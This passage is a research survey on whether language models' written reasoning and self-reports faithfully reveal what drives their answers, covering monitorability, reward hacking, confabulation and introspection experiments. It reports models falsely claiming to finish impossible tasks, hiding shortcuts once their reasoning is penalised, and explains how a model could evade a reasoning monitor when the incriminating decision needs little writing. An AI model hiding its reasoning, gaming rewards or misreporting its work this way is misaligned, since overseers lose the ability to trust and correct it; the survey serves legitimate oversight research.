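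A second experiment by Dhoot casts more doubt on the role of need. It used five types of hint at three levels of difficulty, and measured how much each model needed to write in order to decode each one:

need = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy when answering at once

Models that could decode a hint silently usually wrote out the decoding anyway. The rate of concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and hint, and had little or no connection with whether the model needed to write out the decoding. The models' openness about hints therefore seems to come largely from a tendency to write out their reasoning, rather than a need to, and Dhoot warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

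The experiment also shows that it is hard to guess when a model needs to write out its reasoning. Most of the models had to do so to find the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. Longer numbers made little difference to any of the models. One likely reason is that only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder.

### Longer reasoning

Hints are an artificial test, but Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested OpenAI's models and a few others on a wider range of behaviour, including sabotage, flattery and cheating on impossible tasks. They scored a monitor by multiplying the share of cases it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared, so random guessing scores 0.25. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A monitor given only the reasoning also did much better than one given only the model's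 actions and answers.

Some of the clearest failures came from tasks that no model could complete because the tools were broken or essential information was missing. Models sometimes claimed to have finished anyway, and their reasoning gave no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues point out that a model probably doesn't need to write down any reasoning to tell such a lie, so these failures fit the argument from need.

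But a model can write long reasoning that it doesn't need, and writing more gives it more chances to mention an influence either way. The link with length is a good practical reason to let models write at length, but it is only weak support for premise 4.

### Four levels of need

In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues published a more direct test. They distinguish four levels of need, according to what the model needs its text for, and illustrate them with a model that cheats on a coding task:

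| Level | What the model needs the text for | The cheating model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task and the cheat are both simple |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to write to discover that the task is too hard, but can then cheat in a simple way without planning |
| 2 | Processing the factor the reader cares about | The option of cheating affects its reasoning here and there, but it never stops to work on the cheat |
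| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row, devoted mainly to that factor | The cheat is so complicated that the model has to plan it at length |

A case at one level also meets the conditions of all lower levels. Their 1% limit for a necessary chain of thought applies from level 1 up, so the whole text can be a rationalisation only at level 0. The earlier failures with hints were at level 0, so they don't show whether premise 4 holds for reasoning that a model needs.

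### Counting influenced answers

To find out whether a text leaves out an influence, researchers first have to know that the influence was there. Bürger and colleagues estimate this by deleting one fact from the prompt and seeing how often the model still gets the right answer. Let p₁₁ be the share of right answers when the fact is in the prompt and p₀₁ the share when it isn't, with the model writing out its reasoning both times. Then

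R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

is the smallest share of the right answers that the fact must have influenced. Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction. They use it to estimate, for instance, what share of the lung cancers among smokers would not have occurred at the rate seen in non-smokers.

The articulation rate is the share of right answers whose reasoning credits the fact, meaning that the model actively uses it and doesn't just repeat it from the prompt. The score is

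score = min(1, articulation rate / R)

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient 1,000 times with her age in the prompt and is right 500 times. Without her age, it is right 400 times. Then p₁₁ = 0.50, p₀₁ = 0.40 and R = 0.20, so her age influenced at least 100 of the 500 right answers. If the model credits her age in the text of only 10 of those 500 answers, the articulation rate is 2%. The score is then 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10, which means the model credited her age at most a tenth as often as it should have.

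R is a minimum because a fact can also influence answers that would have been right without it. Guan and colleagues, who used the same fraction earlier, give the example of a model that follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It picks the hinted option 85% of the time, compared with 25% without the hint, so R is 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%. But the hint determined 0.80 / 0.85 of those answers, or about 94%, so a score based on R errs in the model's favor.

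The method can't show which answers the fact influenced. Models choose their words partly at random, and deleting even an irrelevant sentence from the prompt can change the reasoning. Researchers therefore have to compare large numbers of answers rather than rely on a single change.

### Patient sex and thyroid disease

The main results of Bürger and colleagues come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient, such as hormone levels, age and medication. For each pairing of patient and fact that looked promising in a first round, the researchers generated 2,000 texts with the fact and 2,000 without it. They used half of these texts to pick cases and the other half to score them, because using the same texts for both would have made the scores too low.

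They kept only cases in which the fact raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 8 percentage points. For the level 1 score, the model also had to be almost unable to make the diagnosis without writing out its reasoning. Another model then judged whether each text credited the fact.

In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average. A field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never credited either, so both scores were close to zero. The percentages describe only the selected cases, not all patients.

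Errors by the judge don't seem to explain these failures. Its labels matched human labels about 93% to 95% of the time, and when the researchers checked ten texts by hand for each failure, they found no mistakes. On a second medical test, with 48 possible diagnoses, the model's reasoning also named age and sex as influences far too rarely.

Rationalisation can't explain these failures, because they are level 1 cases. The same may be true of some failures with hints, because two other small models sometimes gave a hinted answer that they couldn't have given without writing out their reasoning, and still didn't always credit the hint.

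### When the influence came in

The model might have needed the text only to interpret the hormone levels, and then taken the patient's sex into account in a single forward pass at the end. If so, these are failures at level 1, and premise 4 might still hold at level 2, where the model needs the text to process the factor itself.

Bürger and colleagues tested this with texts that the model had written from prompts that omitted the patient's sex. They cut each text off at 20 points and made the model answer immediately, to find where its diagnosis had settled. At that point they added the patient's sex to the prompt, left the text and its stored vectors unchanged, and had the model recompute only the answer. If the model normally used the patient's sex at the end, this late addition should have changed its answers about as much as including sex from the start.

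The direct effect of adding the patient's sex late was only about 7% of the total effect, and for the thyroxine field it was about 14%. For example, if knowing the patient's sex from the start raised the share of right answers by 10 points, adding it at the end would raise it by only 0.7. Most of the influence must have come in while the model was writing, which suggests that these failures were at level 2 or higher.

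It is less clear whether sex influenced the words the model wrote. The researchers kept the stored vectors fixed along with the text, so sex could have affected either the words or the silent work the model did at each position. If it affected only the silent work, even a perfect reader would have found no sign of it in the text.

Bürger and colleagues suggest several possible mechanisms. The patient's sex might slightly bias many steps towards one diagnosis, or the model might reason about it silently. The model might also compare a hormone level with the normal range for women without saying so. A doctor might then be able to tell from the text which range the model had used, but a judge looking for uses of the patient's sex could easily miss it.

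Bürger and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They tested only harmless behaviour and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to sabotage or to the strongest models. They assume that a fact with a clear effect on the answers was a key factor in the reasoning, though it might only have mattered when the choice was close. Their score also doesn't penalise a model for claiming to have used a fact it didn't use, so a model that always claimed to have used every fact would get a perfect score. This makes good scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from the scores near zero.

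### What might restore monitorability

Bürger and colleagues think reasoning will become monitorable at level 3.m if m is large enough. They make exceptions for models that developers have trained to hide their reasoning, models with strong control over their wording, and models that reason in illegible text. They haven't tested this hypothesis, but they think the hard hints of Emmons and colleagues probably reached this level, and models given those hints reasoned openly.

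OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that a monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics always noticed when Astra had to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task. Astra needed to write out its work on the secret problem, so the monitor could see it.

Needing many forward passes may not be enough, however, because a model could spend them writing unrelated tokens, as Bürger and colleagues note. These tokens can't carry results forward in a standard transformer, so the hypothesis is most plausible when each pass needs the previous one's result.

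### The plotter's notebook

Suppose a man planning to steal a painting knows that the police read his notebook. He can't remember timetables, so he writes down the trains he needs to catch. Without the notebook he would miss his connection, and every entry means what it appears to mean. But he can remember the planned theft without writing it down, so the notebook looks like any commuter's.

The first three premises hold for this notebook and the fourth fails. The same could be true of a model that sabotages a long programming task. It might need pages of notes on file formats and test results, while the decision to sabotage is simple enough to make in one forward pass. The model also wouldn't have to write that decision down for later steps if the prompt or its training led it to make the same decision again at each step.

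OpenAI may have been too optimistic in suggesting that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that take little reasoning. As the notebook shows, a model can also evade a monitor on a task that takes a lot of writing if the incriminating part takes little.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals about a harmful plan depends on which part of the plan is difficult. A thief's notes would look much more suspicious if he had to work out from the guards' shifts when the gallery would be empty than if the hard part were something innocuous. Police can also follow the thief as well as read his notes. Similarly, in tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors generally did best when they could see a model's actions and answers as well as its reasoning.

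### When the model had already decided

Even when a model needs to write, it may settle on its answer partway through and keep going. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for that point in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer from an unfinished text:

- They cut the text off and made the model choose an answer immediately.
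- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden vectors, to predict the answer.
- They asked another model to read the text so far and say which answer, if any, the writer had committed to.

If forced answers and probes predict the final answer well before a reader can, the model has probably already chosen it without saying so. This happened on MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the answer had been more than 90% from the beginning.

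On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods started close to chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe improved and how fast the reader did. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model worked it out.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
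| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows the contrast between easy and hard questions that the argument from need predicts. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions was still about half the gap on easy ones, so a difficult question doesn't guarantee that the reasoning reflects the model's decision as soon as it is made. Need also depended on the model, since the smallest DeepSeek model settled on its answers much later than the largest on the same MMLU questions.

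Signs of doubt in the text are somewhat informative. In 215 of 522 MMLU answers, the probe was at least 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's answer from start to finish. In those answers, the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation less than half as often per step as in the others. But these moments didn't reliably occur close to changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use them to pinpoint when the model switched answers.

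A probe's success shows only that the hidden vectors contain enough information to predict the answer, and the model might just be leaning toward it. Forcing the model to answer early gives more direct evidence of a decision, because it has to answer with what it has so far. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy, which also suggests that the model had decided.

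These methods can identify the part of a text that a model didn't need for its answer, so they help test premise 2. They don't test premise 4, because they show when the model settled on an answer but not what led to it. In the thyroid experiment, the model had to write before it could settle on a diagnosis, but it still left the patient's sex out of its reasoning.

### Penalties on written reasoning

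A model that doesn't need to mention something can learn to stop mentioning it. Guan and colleagues tried to train a model to do this. When they rewarded it for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, it became much harder to monitor, mostly because it wrote far less. Some of its reasoning eventually consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". In another run, they penalised the model for discussing three topics, including cheating. This made it only slightly harder to monitor, and only in one of 13 tests, perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training.

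*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did something similar by accident, when a training run subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

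If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The model kept taking shortcuts while writing less about them, so it can't have needed most of what it had been writing about them in order to take them.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, not training in general, caused the drop. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

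## What constrains a report made after silent reasoning

The argument from need gives no reason to believe a later report, but the report could still be reliable if the model can read its own hidden state and describe what it finds. Researchers have tested this ability in several ways since 2024, and some models have it to some extent.

### Three ways to write the same report

Take the model that answers 7 + 8 × 2 with "23" at once and then, when asked, writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 to get 16 and added 7. It could have produced that sentence in at least three ways:

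- It could read the vectors that the software stored during the silent calculation and put them into words.
- It could work the sum out again while writing, and describe the new calculation.
- It could guess from the question, the answer and the way people usually explain such sums.

The report can use the same words in all three cases. Suppose the model had recalled 23 from its training data. Reading could reveal that, but reworking and guessing would describe a calculation that never happened. Reworking is often a decent substitute for reading, since the same network does the sum both times. But the network may use a different method when it has to answer in one word than when it is asked to explain.

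A different model that sees only the question and the answer can't read the first model's hidden state, so its explanation shows how well the first model's reasoning can be inferred without that access. The first model's self-report is evidence of more than such inference only if it is more accurate than the other model's explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made this comparison. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each model would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation puts right, on balance:

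gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage by which an explanation reduces errors, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

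| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

An outsider's explanation was about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own. Mayne and colleagues take the rest as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. That may be right, but most of these models can write out reasoning before they answer, so they could have drawn on that text. The Gemma models don't, and their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 percentage points. Even that could come from reworking, because a model that considers a patient twice will probably weigh the facts in much the same way. (Some of the explanations also came before the answers, since the researchers varied the order.)

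Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's predictions about itself matched its behaviour less well (0.24) than the average of other models' predictions about themselves did (0.35). Averaging gives the group an advantage by removing some noise, but a model with good access to itself should have been able to overcome that advantage.

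### Adding 36 and 59

Usually nobody knows how a model reached its answer, so nobody can check its report. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once, and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the result is somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95.

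When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them in its head without such examples. People have often written about carrying the 1, but presumably hardly anyone has described combining a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit, so Claude had little to imitate.

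This is the clearest example of the problem because the researchers had evidence of Claude's method that was independent of its report. The report was also specific enough to be proved wrong, and Claude had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about a sum. Psychologists call this kind of explanation a confabulation. It sounds sincere, but the speaker bases it on what is plausible rather than on access to the real cause.

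A report can also be correct just because a plausible guess happens to be true. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude represents Texas internally before it gets to Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California in the hidden state, the answer changed to Sacramento. If Claude explained its original answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, it would be correct, but anyone could have guessed that explanation without examining Claude's internal state.

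One sum in one small model can't show that models never have access to their methods. Anthropic's tracing captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it might have missed something closer to carrying. Claude may also have taken the question as a request to justify the answer rather than to report how it reached it. And addition has a familiar explanation that a model can copy. A model might draw more on its hidden state when it has no such explanation.

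Google's Gemini has confabulated more obviously. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked it to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the rhythm, which it had no means of doing.

Comșa and Shanahan were more impressed when Gemini judged its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. It noted that its recent answers had been consistent and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. They count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting affected the text and the text affected the report. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites later work by Song and colleagues, who found that such reports follow the style of the text even when the real temperature is different, and that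 another model reading the same text judges the temperature just as well. An overseer therefore learns nothing from such a report that they couldn't work out from the text.

### Planting a concept in the hidden state

To show that a model reads its hidden state, researchers can change that state without changing the text and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded the hidden vectors when a model was about to discuss a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and used the difference as a vector for the concept of bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added one of these vectors to its hidden state on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

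At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. On successful trials, the model reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. The model may still have confabulated the rest of its description, such as a claim that the thought felt overly intense.

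In another experiment, more directly relevant to later reports, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then filled in an unrelated answer for the model, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had added the concept of bread to the model's hidden state before the filled-in answer, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it. Adding the concept only after the answer had no such effect.

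A model that only reconsidered the sentence would have found "bread" as odd as before, so the result suggests that the model read something it had stored before the answer. But after accepting "bread" as its own, the model made up a reason why the word had come to mind, which shows that a model can read a real internal state and still explain it falsely.

Later researchers found some of the mechanisms behind such reports. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled words and added a concept vector at one of the words or at none. The model had to identify the word or answer "none". On average, the three models identified the right word in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

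Zou and colleagues traced this to two small groups of attention heads. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select where it reports the change. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different word, the models most often named that word instead. This is strong evidence that the reports depend on the hidden state, at least under favourable conditions like these, where the researchers had picked the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that worked best.

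In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. They conclude that this detection ability comes largely from the later stages of training.

### What the critics found

In the main critique, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The model must not be able to pass using only what is in the prompt, and its report must come from a representation of its own states, not just from a reaction to them.

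Singh and colleagues first looked at experiments in which models had learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. In one experiment, the models read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. A simple classifier trained on the input alone, before any layer of the network had processed it, matched or beat the models' accuracy, even though it had no access to the hidden states. When Singh and colleagues used labels that were still based on the hidden states but no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

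A second set of labels measured how strongly a model held to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. In both experiments, the models could have based their answers on the text of the question rather than on knowledge of themselves.

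Lindsey's injections don't have this flaw, because the text stays the same. But Singh and colleagues tested whether models were detecting an injected thought or just noticing that something was odd. They added trials that left the hidden state alone but included a prompt telling the model it was "obsessed with" some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these as injected thoughts too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when they were given the option of answering that the prompt was the cause. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

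Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change internally and doesn't just translate it directly into an answer. A general sense of oddness also wouldn't explain Lindsey's experiment with the filled-in word, in which injecting the matching concept made the model less likely to call the answer an accident, even compared with injecting random concepts. Singh and colleagues did not retest that experiment.

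For someone who wants to know how a model reached its answer, the definition of introspection matters less than the fact that these tasks test something quite different. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how easy one of the tasks is. They disturbed the hidden state at one of nine sentences, using a vector four times the typical length, and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had disturbed. The model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple classifier reading the model's hidden vectors was right 99.1% of the time.

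The classifier also did better than chance on an untrained network with random weights, so a disturbance of this size is evidently easy to detect. As Rubin and colleagues say, a model that can detect it doesn't necessarily have wider access to its own computation. For example, a model could know that something disturbed sentence 4 without knowing how it added 36 and 59.

The success is also fragile. When Rubin and colleagues made the same change a few layers higher, the model's accuracy dropped to 37.7%. Ferrara (2026), *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such success. Ferrara altered the computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Using the models' answers, you could tell a random altered run from a random normal one 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

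However, the hidden vectors still contained information about the change. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the change, a simple classifier could detect it from these vectors with 75% and 96% accuracy. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was noticeably less confident when its computation had been altered. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a related study, planted a state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a classifier could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer, but the model's reports of it rarely exceeded what the controls produced.

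So stored states can contain the information a report needs without the model using it. Ferrara's models were small, and larger ones may do better. For now, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, seems fair in concluding that models can have privileged access to their own states for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

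### When the intermediate states are gone

A model can use only what the software has kept. An ordinary transformer stores vectors for every layer at every position, so most of the silent calculation stays available to later tokens. But a later token can use a result from layer 40 only from layer 41 onwards. If a result first appears near the top of the network, few layers remain to turn it into words.

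Silent-reasoning designs can leave even less to read. A looped model can be designed to keep separate vectors for every turn of the loop, which takes more memory, or to overwrite them each turn. Suppose a model that overwrites its vectors does the repeated squaring that leads from 5 to 715, with one squaring per turn. When somebody asks how it got there, only the last turn's vectors may be left. An earlier value such as 625 survives only if later vectors happened to retain it, and training for correct answers doesn't reward that.

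The model could still rework the problem and write out the steps. This report would probably be accurate for repeated squaring, which has no known shortcut, but perhaps not for tracking shuffled objects, which has one. Such reports are therefore most trustworthy for problems with only one practical method.

In models like Coconut, the continuous thoughts stay in the sequence and later tokens can attend to them, but describing them wouldn't necessarily explain the answer. In one Coconut variant that Aswal and colleagues trained, removing the continuous thoughts raised accuracy on arithmetic from 30.8% to 39.1%, so even a perfect description of them would have been a poor guide to why the model got a problem right.

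The open models in the introspection experiments above are ordinary transformers that keep their stored vectors. A design that discards its intermediate states may therefore introspect less well than these models did.

### How people explain themselves

People confabulate too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

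Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. The explanations and guesses were often very similar, and where people were right about themselves, the outsiders tended to be right too. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own minds. Mayne and colleagues apply much the same test to language models by comparing a model's explanations with those of other models.

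Ferrara cites other experiments in which people failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice. Lindsey's experiment with the filled-in word is similar, except that the model usually noticed the change until Lindsey altered its hidden state.

Ericsson and Simon were more hopeful in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that a report's accuracy depends on whether the information was in the person's attention at the time and is still in memory when they report it. People can accurately say aloud what they are attending to during a task, often without changing how they do it. Reports made immediately after a short task can also be accurate. Reports get worse when people have forgotten the steps, when the steps were too automatic to enter attention, or when an experimenter asks for reasons that people have to infer.

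Much the same conditions seem to apply to a language model. Its vectors must contain the intermediate result, the software must keep those vectors, and the model must use them when writing its report. Claude's method of adding looks like one of Ericsson and Simon's automatic processes, but the comparison is rough because people don't store a separate record of every layer of their thinking.

Reasoning that a model must write down is like long multiplication on paper. The person looks back at the digits while working, so altering one or writing a false one makes the product wrong. Thinking aloud is different, because the person could have solved the problem just as well in silence. It is useful to psychologists largely because it doesn't affect the task, but this also means the person can say something false and still get the right answer.

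### Good choices and bad reports

The most encouraging evidence for reports made after silent reasoning comes from models that describe their own preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary characters, one of whom was Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights, from −100 to 100, for five features, such as a flat's ceiling height and floor area. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

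Plunkett and colleagues then used new choices to work out which weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations to state them. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions of the models without this training, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense about what people like in a flat can't explain the result. Since the weights were random and the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the models must have learned something about their own preferences.

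A correlation of .54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the real weights unexplained. The experiment also tests general knowledge about how a model tends to choose, which the model may have stored during training, rather than its ability to look back at one particular silent calculation. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models were introspecting. Training the models on accurate reports raised the correlations to about .75.

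Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and followed them through training. They trained the models only to make the choices, not to report on them. After 1,000 steps, a model with 32 billion parameters already chose well, with a correlation of .82 between the weights it used and the ones the researchers intended. But the weights it reported correlated with the ones it used at only about .25. By step 3,000, the correlation for its choices had risen to .92 and the correlation for its reports to .83.

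The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate in this way. For models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation ended up negative.

Atkinson and colleagues found that, inside the large model, information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where they suspect the parts of the network that produce reports could access it. In a second set of models, they measured how far choosing and reporting relied on the same components. Agreement averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. A 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report accurately after ordinary training did much better when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

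Models can therefore gain access to what drives their choices, even without any reward for describing it. But for 2,000 steps, the large model could choose well while misdescribing how it chose, because a wrong report didn't make its choices any worse. Someone who saw only the choices and the confidently stated numbers in the reports could not have told when in training the reports became worth believing without checking them against many more choices or looking inside the model.

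## Making the answer depend on the report

In the preference experiments, a false report had no consequences for the model. A designer might try to change that by building a model that does its task worse when its report is false.

### What fails if the report is false

We can test any such design by asking what goes wrong for the model if its report is false. If the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, false reasoning usually makes the answer wrong or slower to reach, but a false report written after the answer has no effect on it. A grader could penalize that later report, but then the model only has to satisfy the grader. In the designs below, a false report hurts the model's performance on the task itself.

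To be fair, this test has to change the report's content rather than delete the report, because a model may need something in that place without using what it contains. *CALR* (2026) examines a system that passes hidden vectors to a model that produces the answer. Removing or randomising the vectors cut accuracy from 43% to 1%. But accuracy was 42% with vectors taken from a different problem, and 43% with the same fixed vectors for every problem. The answering model relied on having vectors there but hardly used what they held about the problem. The same could happen with a written report.

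### The dilemma

If the model must use the report in its later work, the report is written reasoning again. The argument from need then applies, but the model has to use tokens to write the report, and saving tokens is one of the main reasons for reasoning silently. If the model can do that work without the report, the report takes fewer tokens or none, but a false report doesn't harm the work.

Designs that add an explanation to silent reasoning seem to give up the constraint that the answer must depend on the report. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) presents a model that takes an image and a question, reasons in continuous thoughts, and produces an answer and an explanation in words. The answer would presumably be the same if the explanation were false. The paper also points out that people can't write example solutions for continuous thoughts as they can for written steps,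 because nobody knows what a correct continuous thought looks like.

Keeping the constraint may be less of a burden than it seems, though. The report only has to contain what the model needs to carry on, not every step. A model could be designed to work silently for a while, write a little, and then depend on what it wrote.

### Restarting from a summary

Suppose a model reasons silently for k steps and then writes a summary. The software deletes the question and the model's hidden state, including all stored vectors, and the model continues from the text of the summary alone.

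In the repeated squaring example from earlier, the model starts from 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,003. It has to do 12 squarings, can do one per silent step, and stops every four steps to write a summary. The first summary has to include the rule, the number of squarings left and the current value, 137. The second gives 324 as the current value, and the final answer is 953. If the model writes 173 instead of 137 in the first summary, it ends up with 222. A reader sees 137 and 324, but not the 25, 625 and 458 that came before 137.

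The value of k determines how much the model can do between summaries. The next table uses invented numbers for a task that takes 1,200 silent steps and a model that needs 60 tokens per summary.

| k | Summaries the model depends on | Tokens in them | Longest silent stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,199 | 71,940 | 1 step |
| 10 | 119 | 7,140 | 10 steps |
| 100 | 11 | 660 | 100 steps |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 steps |

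This is ordinary written reasoning when k = 1, but when k = 1,200, the model finishes reasoning before it writes anything, so any summary is a report written afterward.

Sheffield and colleagues count the opaque depth of a stretch of k silent steps as k times the depth of one forward pass, which they put at no more than 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. A model of that size taking 100 silent steps would have a depth of about 195,000, more than eleven times that of any open model that reasons in writing. To stay below the deepest of those models, it could take no more than eight silent steps between summaries. So the compromise is real, but a k large enough to save many tokens also leaves room for a lot of hidden work.

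Accuracy after the restart measures what the summary carried. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gets 80% of problems right without interruption, 74% when it restarts from its own summary and 2% when it restarts from another problem's summary. Then

share carried = (74 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 92%

This is 92% of what the hidden state contributed to right answers, which may be a tiny part of what it contained. If the model can still see the question, it can also solve it from scratch. It might then get 60% right even with the wrong summary, and a score of 74% with the right one would be much less impressive.

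A developer could also restart the model only occasionally. If the model can't detect a coming restart while writing, it has an incentive to make every summary good enough to restart from. With restarts in 5% of runs, and assuming a false summary does as badly as another problem's, always writing false ones would lower average accuracy by 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 percentage points, which is a weak but real constraint. In the other 95% of runs, however, the hidden state survives, so the limit on silent depth no longer applies.

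### Models that already restart from text

In the closest existing designs, the model reasons in writing and then deletes most of what it wrote. These designs test restarting from the text that remains, but not the silent reasoning that would come before it.

In *Accordion-Thinking*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to write detailed reasoning, summarise it and continue from only the question and the summaries. They rewarded only correct answers in the right format, so a summary that left out something essential tended to receive no reward. At first the models did worse on mathematics when they lost the details than when they kept them, but the gap closed during training.

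The reward seems to matter here. Yang and colleagues found that imitating example summaries wasn't enough, and *InftyThink+* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument. A summary must be short but still support correct reasoning afterwards, and a model that copies the look of good summaries hasn't learned which details its own next step will need.

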